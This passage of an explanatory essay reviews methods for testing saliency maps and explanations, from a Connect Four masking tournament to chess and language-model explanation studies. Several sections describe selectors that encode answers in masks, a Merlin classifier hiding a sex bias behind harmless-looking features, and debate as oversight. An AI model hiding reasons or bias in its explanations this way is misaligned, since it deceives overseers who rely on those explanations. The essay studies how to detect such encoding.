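| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X fell almost to the level of guessing. Like L2X, INVASE and BASE-X train their selector and predictor networks together. Jethani and colleagues propose REAL-X as a remedy. It trains its predictor on random masks and its selector to work with that predictor.

PI-50 has the same role in the tournament as EVAL-X does here. Training PI-50 on random masks was a good decision because it cannot have learned the patterns in any particular saliency method's masks. ROAR lacks this protection because it retrains on the chosen masks. *Don't be fooled* (2023) warns that such retrained networks can give high scores to methods that encode the label in the locations of the removed features. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) adds that maps with less information about the model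 can score better on ROAR. It also finds that post-processing that ignores the model often improves the score, apparently because the test favours blurry maps.

EVAL-X also has a mismatch between random and chosen masks, and the mismatch is larger than PI-50's. Almost all its training pictures of digits had between 350 and 434 visible pixels, so a picture with one visible pixel was far outside its training data. This hardly matters for L2X, since nobody could read a digit from one pixel, but it may have lowered the scores of other methods that select few pixels. PI-50's training rule is better in this respect because it makes every number of hidden colours within its range about equally likely.

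Jethani and colleagues also asked two radiologists to rank the four methods' explanations of 50 chest X-rays. REAL-X came first almost every time, with an average rank of 1.08, and L2X came last with 3.57. EVAL-X was right in only 52 to 54% of cases when given the other three methods' selections, and guessing would be right in about 50%. Its accuracy therefore showed that these selections were poor but couldn't reproduce the radiologists' ranking of those three methods.

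Some omissions are harder to detect. In one artificial dataset, the sign of one feature determines which of the others affect the answer. A selector can leave this feature out and still reveal its sign through which of the others it selects. L2X included the feature in only 24% of cases, while REAL-X always included it. But EVAL-X's accuracy was 68.4% with L2X's selections and 68.6% with REAL-X's, so the omission barely changed the score.

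### Ordinary saliency maps also carry information

Masks can encode extra information even when no selector was trained to choose them. *Saliency Methods are Encoders* (2024) tested ordinary saliency methods on networks that had learned small logic puzzles, then retrained a model on the inputs each method masked. For puzzles built around XOR, where the answer depends on whether two inputs differ, the masks consistently carried extra information. On simpler puzzles, the masks from several methods, including Integrated Gradients and DeepLift, rarely did.

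Some of this is unavoidable, because any method that selects features by importance also reveals something about the features it leaves out to an observer who knows how it works. If a Connect Four masker always reveals the most important pieces, a player that knows this can infer that the hidden ones probably don't form a threat. A person who reads a saliency map makes the same inference. PI-50 can't, because the hidden pieces in its training were as likely to be important as any others. It has to guard against threats that an informed player could rule out, which may be one reason even good methods lost most of their games against the full board. Continuing PI-50's training on DeepShap's masks and repeating the matches would show how much it could gain from knowing the method.

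Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, make the idea precise. Write M(x) for the set of features that a method selects for input x, and y for the answer. The explanation encodes if, for some selections S with visible values a,

$$P(y\mid x_S=a,\ M(x)=S)\neq P(y\mid x_S=a)$$

The right side uses only the visible values. The left side also uses the fact that the method selected these features and no others. When L2X selects a single pixel, the left side is close to 1 for the correct digit, while the right side is low for every digit.

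By this definition, "always show red" is not encoding. The ten red colours, together with the occupied cells and the rules, already determine the board, so knowing why the masker chose them adds no information about it. A test that detected all encoding would still miss this strategy, which is flawed because it conveys the whole position without identifying the part that mattered.

ROAR learns the left side of the definition, including any code. EVAL-X approximates the right side, which ignores the code but doesn't penalise it. Under EVAL-X, an explanation with a code and fairly informative values can therefore still score higher than one without a code whose values are less informative. Puli and colleagues prove that neither score always ranks explanations without encoding above those with it, and they propose another, STRIPE-X, that does. They also found encoding in explanations that a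 large language model generated for a sentiment-analysis task.

A masker can also score well with an evaluator trained on random masks by choosing real features that make the evaluator predict the desired label. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) demonstrated this with movie reviews. One strategy looked up the model's predicted label and picked words from the review that are statistically typical of that label, without examining how the model had reached its prediction. With selections of 10 to 100 words, EVAL-X's scores never fell by 10%, the paper's threshold for flagging a method as encoding. A second strategy queried the evaluator to find a single word that made it predict the desired label.

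The FW method has the same kind of access in the tournament, because it searches for colours that make PI-50 keep its move. Its results on the winning-move test showed that it can succeed with the wrong pieces without sharing a secret convention with the player. Training with random masks prevents the player from learning such a convention, but a masker can still show it accurate information that is irrelevant to the decision.

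### A second masker that tries to deceive

Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2024) add an opponent in *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*. Stephan Wäldchen and Sebastian Pokutta worked on both this paper and the Connect Four experiments. The names come from a type of interactive proof in computer science, where a verifier checks evidence from a prover it can't trust. Arthur is a classifier that sees only a few features of each input. Merlin selects features that should lead Arthur to the correct class, and Morgana selects features that should lead it to a wrong one. Arthur isn't told which of them selected the features, and it may answer "Don't know".

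Suppose Arthur has to distinguish pictures of boats from pictures of islands, and both kinds show sea and sky. Without Morgana, Merlin can reveal a patch of sea for every boat and a patch of sky for every island, and Arthur can learn that sea means "boat" and sky means "island". Morgana can then make Arthur answer "island" for a picture of a boat by revealing its sky. Arthur therefore learns to answer "Don't know" to sea and sky, and Merlin has to show part of the boat or the island instead.

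Two measurable quantities describe how well this works:

- Completeness: with Merlin's features, Arthur names the correct class in at least a share 1 − ε_c of cases, in each class.
- Soundness: with Morgana's features, Arthur names the wrong class in at most a share ε_s of cases, in each class. "Don't know" does not count as wrong.

From these, the researchers derive a lower bound on the precision of Merlin's features. To measure precision, take a random input, let Merlin select a feature from it, and then draw another input that contains the same feature. Precision is the probability that both inputs belong to the same class. It ignores Merlin's reasons for the selection, so a code cannot raise it. The bound is

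$$\mathrm{Pr}(M)\ \ge\ 1-\varepsilon_c-\frac{\kappa\,\alpha^{-1}\varepsilon_s}{1-\varepsilon_c+\kappa\,\alpha^{-1}B^{-1}\varepsilon_s}$$

B is the ratio of the larger class to the smaller one. The number α is Morgana's success rate divided by Merlin's on inputs that contain one of his convincing features. She has to be about as good as he is at finding those features, but she doesn't have to be a perfect deceiver.

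The number κ measures a property of the data called asymmetric feature correlation. Suppose one class has six pictures, each of a different fish, and a seventh picture of six fruits. The other class has six pictures, each of one of those fruits, and a seventh of all six fish. Every fish and every fruit appears once in each class, so no single one is evidence for either, and the precision is 0.5. But Merlin can reveal a fish for the first class and a fruit for the second, which fails in only one picture out of seven per class. Morgana can exploit this only in those same pictures, so both error rates are 1/7. Here κ is 6, and the formula guarantees a precision of at least 0.36, which is correct but too low to be useful. Assuming κ = 1 would give a guarantee of 0.71, which is false because the precision is only 0.5.

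With both errors at 5%, equal classes and κ = α = 1, the guaranteed precision is 0.90. With κ = 10 it drops to 0.61, not much better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. Nobody can compute κ for most real datasets, and in theory it can grow exponentially with the number of features. Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues assume that κ and α stay moderate in practice, and conjecture that Merlin would struggle to find a harmful set of features even where one exists. The proof also covers only two classes and requires every input to have a definite class. Completeness and soundness are easy to measure, but the guarantee also depends on these assumptions.

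They tested the bound on handwritten digits, separating 2s from 4s and 6s from 9s. These pictures are simple enough that several contain the same selected pixels, so they could estimate the precision directly. One of Merlin's selections from a 4 occurred in 13 pictures, all of them 4s, and one from a 2 occurred in 16, all of them 2s. The bound was close to the measured precision for large selections but far below it for small ones, partly because Arthur tended to stop recognizing one of the two classes. In ten training runs, the bound never exceeded the measured precision. This fits the assumption about κ and α, but it is a weak test of the assumption when the bound is far below the true value.

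A second experiment, with five digits, showed Morgana's effect. Without her, Arthur and Merlin kept their error rate low even with very few pixels, although the pixels revealed little about the digit. With Morgana and a soundness error below 5%, this hidden communication disappeared, and Arthur made more mistakes when Merlin could show only a few pixels.

The same approach made it harder to hide a bias. Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues trained a classifier on census data to accept only men, let Merlin reveal one feature per person, and penalised him for revealing sex. Without Morgana, he revealed education for men and working hours for women, so Arthur could discriminate while the explanation looked harmless. When Arthur had to be at least 90% sound, Merlin went back to revealing sex. A larger penalty stopped this, but it also stopped the discrimination, as accuracy fell to 45%. When the researchers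 put back marital status and relationship, which they had removed from the data, Merlin could hide sex and still reach 71%. He did this mainly by revealing the relationship feature, which includes values such as husband and wife. The guarantee allows this because the feature is informative.

One could add a deceptive masker to the existing Connect Four test without retraining PI-50. In positions where the agent has a winning move, the masker would reveal the half of the colours most likely to make it play something else. If this often succeeded, the agent's move under a mask would be weak evidence that the visible pieces justify that move. PI-50 cannot answer "Don't know", so some failures would only mean that it had too little information.

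Morgana would not stop a masker from always showing red, because she can mislead only with an incomplete picture, and a player that counts correctly has a complete one. Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues discuss an alternative better suited to this problem, from work by Yu and colleagues in 2019. It gives the selected features to one classifier and the rest to another, and rewards the selector if the first succeeds and the second fails. If the masker shows all the red pieces, the other half is all blue and determines the board just as well, so the strategy fails the test. The tournament could add a similar check by letting PI-50 play with the lowest-ranked half of the colours. A good method should then do worse than Random. This check can also miss some codes, such as the fish and fruit selections, which would pass it in most pictures.

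### Two debaters and a judge

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, also used opposing selectors, but showed the judge evidence from both sides at once. They trained a judge to recognise handwritten digits from a few randomly chosen pixels. Then two agents that could see the whole picture took turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one:

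| Pixels shown | Judge's accuracy, random pixels | Judge's accuracy, debate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 88.9% |

Like PI-50, the judge trained on randomly selected features and then received deliberately selected ones. The improvement shows that such a judge can benefit from well-chosen features without learning a code for them. The debaters also faced an opponent who could reveal contrary evidence. A saliency method in the tournament doesn't, because the other team's masker never adds anything to what the method's player sees.

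However, a debate can reach the right answer with uninformative features. Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues construct an example in which one class contains the pairs (1, 2), (3, 4), (5, 6) and so on, and the other contains (3, 2), (5, 4), (7, 6) and so on. Except at the ends of these lists, each number appears once in each class, so a single number doesn't indicate the class. Arthur can still identify the class if Merlin always reveals the smaller number in the pair and Arthur picks the matching pair with the largest sum. For (3, 4), Merlin reveals the 3, which fits both (3, 4) and (3, 2), and Arthur correctly picks (3, 4) because its sum is larger.

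In a debate, Morgana can't break this code. She can only repeat the 3 or reveal the 4, which completes the pair and confirms the answer. If Arthur saw only her evidence, she could reveal just the 4, and he would wrongly pick (5, 4).

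## Does the approach work beyond Connect Four?

Training a player on masked inputs works best under four conditions. First, the player can find legal moves from what remains visible. Second, the input has a small number of discrete features, so that training covers many patterns of hidden features. Third, hidden features are hard to guess from their neighbours, since otherwise hiding them removes little information. Fourth, each game ends in a clear result that tends to improve when the player has more information.

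Connect Four, the only game for which Wäldchen and colleagues report results, meets all four conditions. Other games meet only some of them:

| Game | Are legal moves still visible? | Features to hide | Can neighbours give them away? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | Yes | Colours of up to 42 pieces | Rarely | Win, draw or loss |
| Hex (11 × 11) | Yes | Colours of up to 121 stones | Sometimes | Win or loss |
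| Go (19 × 19) | Mostly | Colours of up to 361 stones | Often | Win or loss |
| Draughts | No | Colour and rank of up to 24 pieces | Sometimes | Win, draw or loss |
| Chess | No | Colour and type of up to 32 pieces | Often in common formations | Win, draw or loss |
| Atari | Yes | 28,224 pixel values | Almost always | Score |

### Hex and Go

Hex is the closest match to Connect Four. Players take turns placing stones on a rhombus of hexagonal cells, and each tries to link two opposite edges with a chain of their own colour. Every empty cell is a legal move, stones never leave the board, and a draw is impossible. The main drawback of moving to Hex is the extra computation. With 60 stones on the board, a Shapley map based on 26,500 orders takes about 1.6 million network evaluations, three times as many as for 20 pieces in Connect Four. The loophole of revealing only one colour also remains,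 because the players' stone counts differ by at most one.

The approach suits Go less well than Wäldchen and colleagues suggest when they name the game alongside Hex. Players capture stones by surrounding them, and most rule sets forbid a move that leaves the player's own stones completely surrounded unless it captures something. If all the neighbours of an empty point are occupied, the legality of a move there can therefore depend on their colours. The ko rule, which forbids retaking a stone at once if this would repeat the previous position, depends on the last move, so a player without memory cannot apply it. The player can always pass, but it cannot identify every legal move.

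Stones of one colour also tend to form connected groups in Go, so a hidden stone in the middle of a black area is probably black. But unlike in Connect Four and Hex, captures in Go upset the balance between the colours, so a player can't work out the hidden stones exactly by counting the visible ones. If the ranking of saliency methods from Connect Four reappeared in Go, counting would be an unlikely explanation.

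### When the hidden piece decides which moves are legal

A chess player has to know what a piece is before moving it. In draughts, captures are compulsory, so the hidden colour of a single piece can determine whether any other move is legal. Wäldchen and colleagues suggest filtering out illegal moves, as the Go program AlphaGo does. A program with access to the full board would set the probability of every illegal move to zero before the player chooses.

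A filter that removes illegal moves reveals nothing about the colours in Connect Four, but in chess it would let the hidden information influence the move. Suppose the player doesn't know whether one of its pieces is a rook or a bishop, and gives a probability of 60% to a rook move and 40% to a bishop move. If the piece is a bishop, the filter removes the rook move, and the player makes the bishop move every time, just as if it had seen the piece. A bad masker would benefit from this more than a good one, so the difference between their win rates would shrink.

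A better solution would be to hide only the types of the opposing pieces, which would give the masker at most 16 features to choose from. The player would always see its own pieces and the location of every opposing piece. It would then know how each of its pieces can move, but not always whether a move exposes its king. The game could allow such moves and let the opponent win by taking the king, as in reconnaissance blind chess, a variant in which players normally can't see the opponent's pieces. Castling and en passant captures would need special treatment.

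### Taking chess pieces off the board

Another way to explain a chess position is to remove pieces instead of hiding them. Spinnato (2025), in *Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP*, computes approximate Shapley values for all the pieces except the kings. The program takes different sets of pieces off the board and evaluates each remaining position with Stockfish. It converts Stockfish's score s, measured in hundredths of a pawn, into a winning probability for White:

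$$p(s)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-0.00368\,s}}$$

A one-pawn advantage gives White a probability of 0.59. With only the two kings left, the value is 0.5, so the scores of all the pieces add up to the position's value minus 0.5.

Some of the results agree with ordinary chess advice. In one position, a black rook with little room to move contributes 0.32 in Black's favour, while a more mobile white rook contributes 0.56 in White's. In another, a white pawn on f4 gets a score in Black's favour because it blocks White's own checkmates in several of the reduced positions. The method is practical for up to about 14 pieces besides the kings, and scoring that many takes around five minutes. It cannot score the kings, even in a position from a tournament game where the best move is a king move.

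Removing pieces can also produce illegal positions. Suppose it is White's turn, and a black knight stands between a white rook and the black king. Without the knight, Black would be in check on White's turn, which the rules don't allow. Spinnato's program then gives the turn to Black and, if the position is still illegal, assigns the position a value of 0.5. The knight's score therefore mixes the value of the knight with the value of an extra turn.

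Hammersborg and Strümke (2023), in *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents*, raise a more basic objection to this kind of method. They argue that removing or adding a single chess piece usually changes the whole character of a position, so it is hard to isolate what any one piece contributes. Spinnato partly agrees, acknowledging that a piece's score is an average over many boards and doesn't equal the change in evaluation from removing the piece from the actual board.

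The objection is convincing for removing pieces but weaker for hiding information about them. Removing Black's queen changes the position that Stockfish evaluates. If a masker hides the queen's type, the position stays the same and only the player's knowledge changes. Removal can show what a piece is worth to its side, but hiding is better suited to finding out which information a move depended on.

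### A masker for a chess network

Hammersborg and Strümke built a masker for chess. They wanted a map that is certain to include everything the network uses, so they trained a masker together with a copy of a strong open-source chess network:

1. The original network produces its move probabilities for a full position.
2. The masker assigns a probability to each combination of a square and a kind of piece, and draws at random which of these 768 entries the copy may see.
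3. The copy tries to reproduce the original's move probabilities from the visible entries.
4. Training rewards accurate copying and penalises the masker for showing too much.

The copy has no access to what the masker hides, and the masker's probabilities serve as the saliency map. Hammersborg and Strümke judged by eye that most maps of chess puzzles captured what was needed to solve them. But in a puzzle with checkmate in one move, the king under attack got a low score. They suspected that the copy could infer the king's position because the king stood next to a rook in a formation common in real games. When they moved the king to a more unusual square, its score rose considerably.

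This is the problem that a feature can be inferred from its neighbours. The map correctly showed that the copy didn't need to see the king, but a reader would wrongly conclude that the king's position didn't matter to the checkmate. The copy also has no equivalent of Connect Four's open grid, so a hidden piece looks the same as an empty square.

Hammersborg and Strümke warn that penalising visible pieces may lead the masker to obscure information instead of removing it. The concern is justified, because Jethani and colleagues found that the same kind of joint training can produce selectors that encode the answer in the mask. If the copy were trained on random masks first and the masker fitted to it afterwards, nothing in the copy's training would reward learning such a code. This might also stabilise training, which was unstable for many of Hammersborg and Strümke's combinations of copy and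 masker.

### Changing the game instead of the picture

Atari games meet two of the conditions easily, since every joystick action is always available and the game keeps a score. There is no opposing player, but researchers could compare saliency methods by the scores their players reach from the same starting positions. The difficulty is that hiding half of the pixels at random removes very little information, because a hidden pixel usually resembles its neighbours and the same pixel on the previous screen. Hiding whole objects would remove more, but a screen with an enemy hidden would look like a safe situation, so the player would need a separate signal that something is there.

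In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), whose survey found experimental support for only three of 46 claims based on saliency maps, tested such claims without masks. They used Toybox, a version of several Atari games whose internal state researchers can edit. They could move a wall or an enemy, for instance, and let the game draw the new screen, so no picture contained grey squares or blurred patches. They then recomputed three kinds of saliency map and checked whether the result fitted the claim.

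Saliency maps of agents playing Breakout highlight the area around a tunnel in the wall of bricks, but this is poor evidence for the popular claim that the agents learn a general strategy of aiming the ball through tunnels. If the claim were true, the highlighted area should follow the tunnel when the researchers shift the bricks sideways. Instead, the tunnel became less salient when they moved it left and more salient when they moved it right. Moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore the original pattern. The high saliency therefore depended at least partly on the tunnel's position.

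In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the score display was often as salient as the agent's own character. Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed score in four ways, such as fixing it at one number or making it count down from 3,000. The changes reduced the agent's reward by varying amounts, but the saliency of the display stayed much the same. The correlations between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.04 to 0.27, and only one of the four was statistically significant.

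In the third test, the researchers checked whether enemies in Amidar become more salient as they approach the player. Over 1,000 frames of ordinary play, two of the five enemies showed weak but statistically significant correlations between distance and saliency, in opposite directions. When the researchers changed the enemies' positions directly, none of the five correlations was larger than 0.07, and none was significant.

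Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps can suggest hypotheses about an agent but can't confirm them. Their experiments support this, though they do not show that the maps were unfaithful. In the Amidar test, the maps marked the score display as important, and changing the display did make the agent play worse. The test contradicted a further assumption, that a stronger highlight means a larger effect on play. Some of the lost reward may also come from unfamiliar input. Toybox can draw a score that counts down from 3,000, for example, but the agent never saw one in training.

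Editing the game is a good way to test a specific claim about one agent. It's less suited to ranking saliency methods, because someone has to think of a claim and design a change to the game for each test, whereas the Connect Four tournament can run thousands of games without further human input.

### Would the ranking hold for an ordinary network?

Most people who use saliency maps want to explain ordinary networks, which have never trained on masked inputs. Wäldchen and colleagues recommend their approach mainly for evaluating saliency methods. Its usefulness therefore depends on whether a ranking obtained with PI-50 also holds for networks like FI, the agent that always saw the full board in training. The tournament doesn't show whether it does, because PI-50 was the player in every match.

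Saliency methods may work differently on PI-50 and FI because PI-50 has learned to recognise a threat from only some of its pieces, while FI has never had to. Masked training may also change the gradients around a full board, which several of these methods rely on. Methods that compare the input with zero may suit PI-50 better, because FI never learned that a zero can mean "colour unknown".

Entering FI as a player would not settle the question, since its play collapses when colours are hidden. The winning-move test offers a simpler comparison because most of the saliency methods can explain FI on a full board. The experiment would have four steps:

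1. Train at least five agents of each kind, starting from different random parameters.
2. Collect 500 positions in which all the agents are at least 90% sure of the same winning move.
3. Compute gradient maps, Guided Backpropagation, LRP, DeepTaylor, SmoothGrad and DeepShap for every agent, and count how often each method ranks the pieces of the winning line highest.
4. Compare the order of the methods between agents of the same kind and between agents of different kinds.

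If the order varied as much among the FI agents as between FI and PI-50 agents, there would be no evidence that masked training changes the ranking. The tournament ranking would not hold for FI agents if they all produced one order and the PI-50 agents all produced another. The FW method and Shapley values would have to be excluded, because both evaluate boards with hidden colours.

This would cover only positions with an immediate win. To cover more positions, researchers could train a model to imitate FI on masked boards, show it the half of the colours that each method ranks highest, and count how often it picks FI's move. Hammersborg and Strümke's copy of a chess network is a precedent for the imitation step. The model could still favour some methods for reasons unrelated to FI, so agreement between the two experiments would be more convincing than either result alone.

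### Masked training for text and images

The question of transfer does not arise if people use the same network that was trained on masked inputs. Several researchers have done this outside games.

*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) calls its version Counterfactual Training. For every text in a training batch, the program adds a copy with the same label, keeping a random 5, 10, 20 or 50% of the words and replacing the rest. Choosing the words with a saliency method would take too long, because common methods run the network hundreds or thousands of times to explain one prediction. The resulting models performed much better on partly deleted texts than models with standard training.

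A film review can keep its label "positive" after 95% of its words are deleted, because cross-entropy training still has a single best answer for such a text. The reward used to train PI-100 had no single best answer, which left the agent's moves arbitrary.

The mix of training inputs also differs from PI-50's. Half the texts in each batch are complete, which should help the model stay accurate on ordinary texts. PI-50's training used a complete board on only one turn in ten when there were 20 pieces. But it covered every number of hidden colours within PI-50's range, while the text model's training included no incomplete texts with more than half their words. A deletion test usually begins by removing a few words, so its first steps produce texts of this kind. The model can probably handle them, but it would be safer to sample the share of remaining words from the whole range during training.

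*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) starts from masked language models, which learn by predicting words that a special marker has replaced. Masked fine-tuning then trains the model on its actual task, such as classifying texts, with some words still masked. A tester can therefore mask words in the fine-tuned model's input without producing an input unlike its training data. The paper checks this with a statistical test for out-of-distribution inputs.

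The paper also introduces signed versions of existing importance scores, which separate words that support a prediction from words that count against it. In the Connect Four tournament, the masker discards this difference by summing absolute values. F-Fidelity, a later evaluation method, also fine-tunes a model with random masks before running a deletion test.

These methods solve the problem of unfamiliar gaps but not redundancy. Neighbouring words often make a missing word easy to guess, and masked language models are trained to guess missing words. In "the film was dull, slow and far too long", deleting "dull" changes little because the other descriptions are also negative. A deletion test would then show that the word was unnecessary, even if it strongly influenced the prediction for the complete sentence. Similarly, Shapley values gave little credit to pieces that PI-50 could do without.

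Text classification has no equivalent of winning a game either, so these tests measure how much the model's output changes. One advantage over win rates is that a map can't score well by helping the model avoid mistakes.

### Recovering a chess move from a written explanation

Language models can explain a move in words, which raises the same question of whether the explanation is related to the decision. Parfenova (2026), in *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?*, tests this with a set-up like the masker and the player. One model chooses a move in a chess puzzle and writes an explanation. A program removes every direct mention of the move, and a second model, the decoder, must name the move from the position and the remaining text. The share of correct answers is called the explanation's move recoverability.

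The main experiment used 200 endgame puzzles from the chess site Lichess. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the explanations in three styles: brief, step-by-step calculation and teaching. When GPT-4.1-mini was also the decoder, it named the writer's move in 38 to 40% of cases. It named the correct solution in only 6 to 9%, mainly because the writer had rarely found it.

The first figure measures whether the explanation fits the decision, and the second measures whether the explanation leads to a good move. The tournament's win rates correspond only to the second figure.

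However, the figure of 38 to 40% is probably too flattering. A decoder that is the same model as the writer may prefer the same move without reading the explanation. With Llama-3.3-70B as the decoder, recovery fell to about 7%, and with Qwen3-32B it was between 6 and 10%. Parfenova then ran these two decoders on 50 puzzles with different combinations of position and text. This is how often their first guess was the writer's move:

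| What the decoder received | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Position only | 4.7% | 0.7% |
| Explanation only | 0% | 0% |
| Position and masked explanation | 7.3% | 2.0% |
| Position and explanation from another puzzle | 0.7% | 1.3% |
| Position and unmasked explanation | 68.0% | 73.7% |

Adding the masked explanations to the position raised the success rate by only about one to three percentage points, too little to rule out chance. Almost all the success with complete explanations came from reading the move directly from the explanation. Without the position-only control, a reader might have attributed the full 7.3% to the masked explanations.

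Explanations for the wrong puzzle made performance worse. In a separate test, Qwen2.5-32B ranked every legal move in the same 50 puzzles by probability. With the position alone, the correct move was among its top three in 42% of the puzzles used to test brief explanations. Adding a brief explanation from another puzzle reduced this to 26%. For step-by-step calculations, the share fell from 40% to 22%. Irrelevant text can therefore change how a model ranks moves, much as misleading saliency maps made chess players worse at solving puzzles.

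The recovery rates may be low because the explanations lacked the necessary information or because the decoder was unfamiliar with text full of gaps. Deletion tests have the same ambiguity. Llama returned a readable move in 51% of cases with the position alone but in only 44% with the masked explanation, and unreadable answers counted as failures. Fine-tuning a decoder on chess texts with randomly deleted words would help separate the two causes, as masked training did for PI-50. All the models were also weak at these puzzles, and a better player might write explanations that are easier to decode.

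Even a high recovery rate would need careful interpretation. In pawn endings, the decoder recovered the writer's move in 55% of cases when the explanation mentioned a typical theme, such as promoting a pawn, and in 26% when it did not. The writer's moves were only slightly more accurate when a theme was mentioned (14% compared with 11%). In rook endings, explanations that mentioned a typical theme had higher recovery rates, but the moves were less accurate. Familiar phrases may lead the decoder to the kind of move that usually goes with them. Parfenova therefore treats recoverability as a measure of whether an explanation is consistent with a move, not as direct evidence of how the model chose it.
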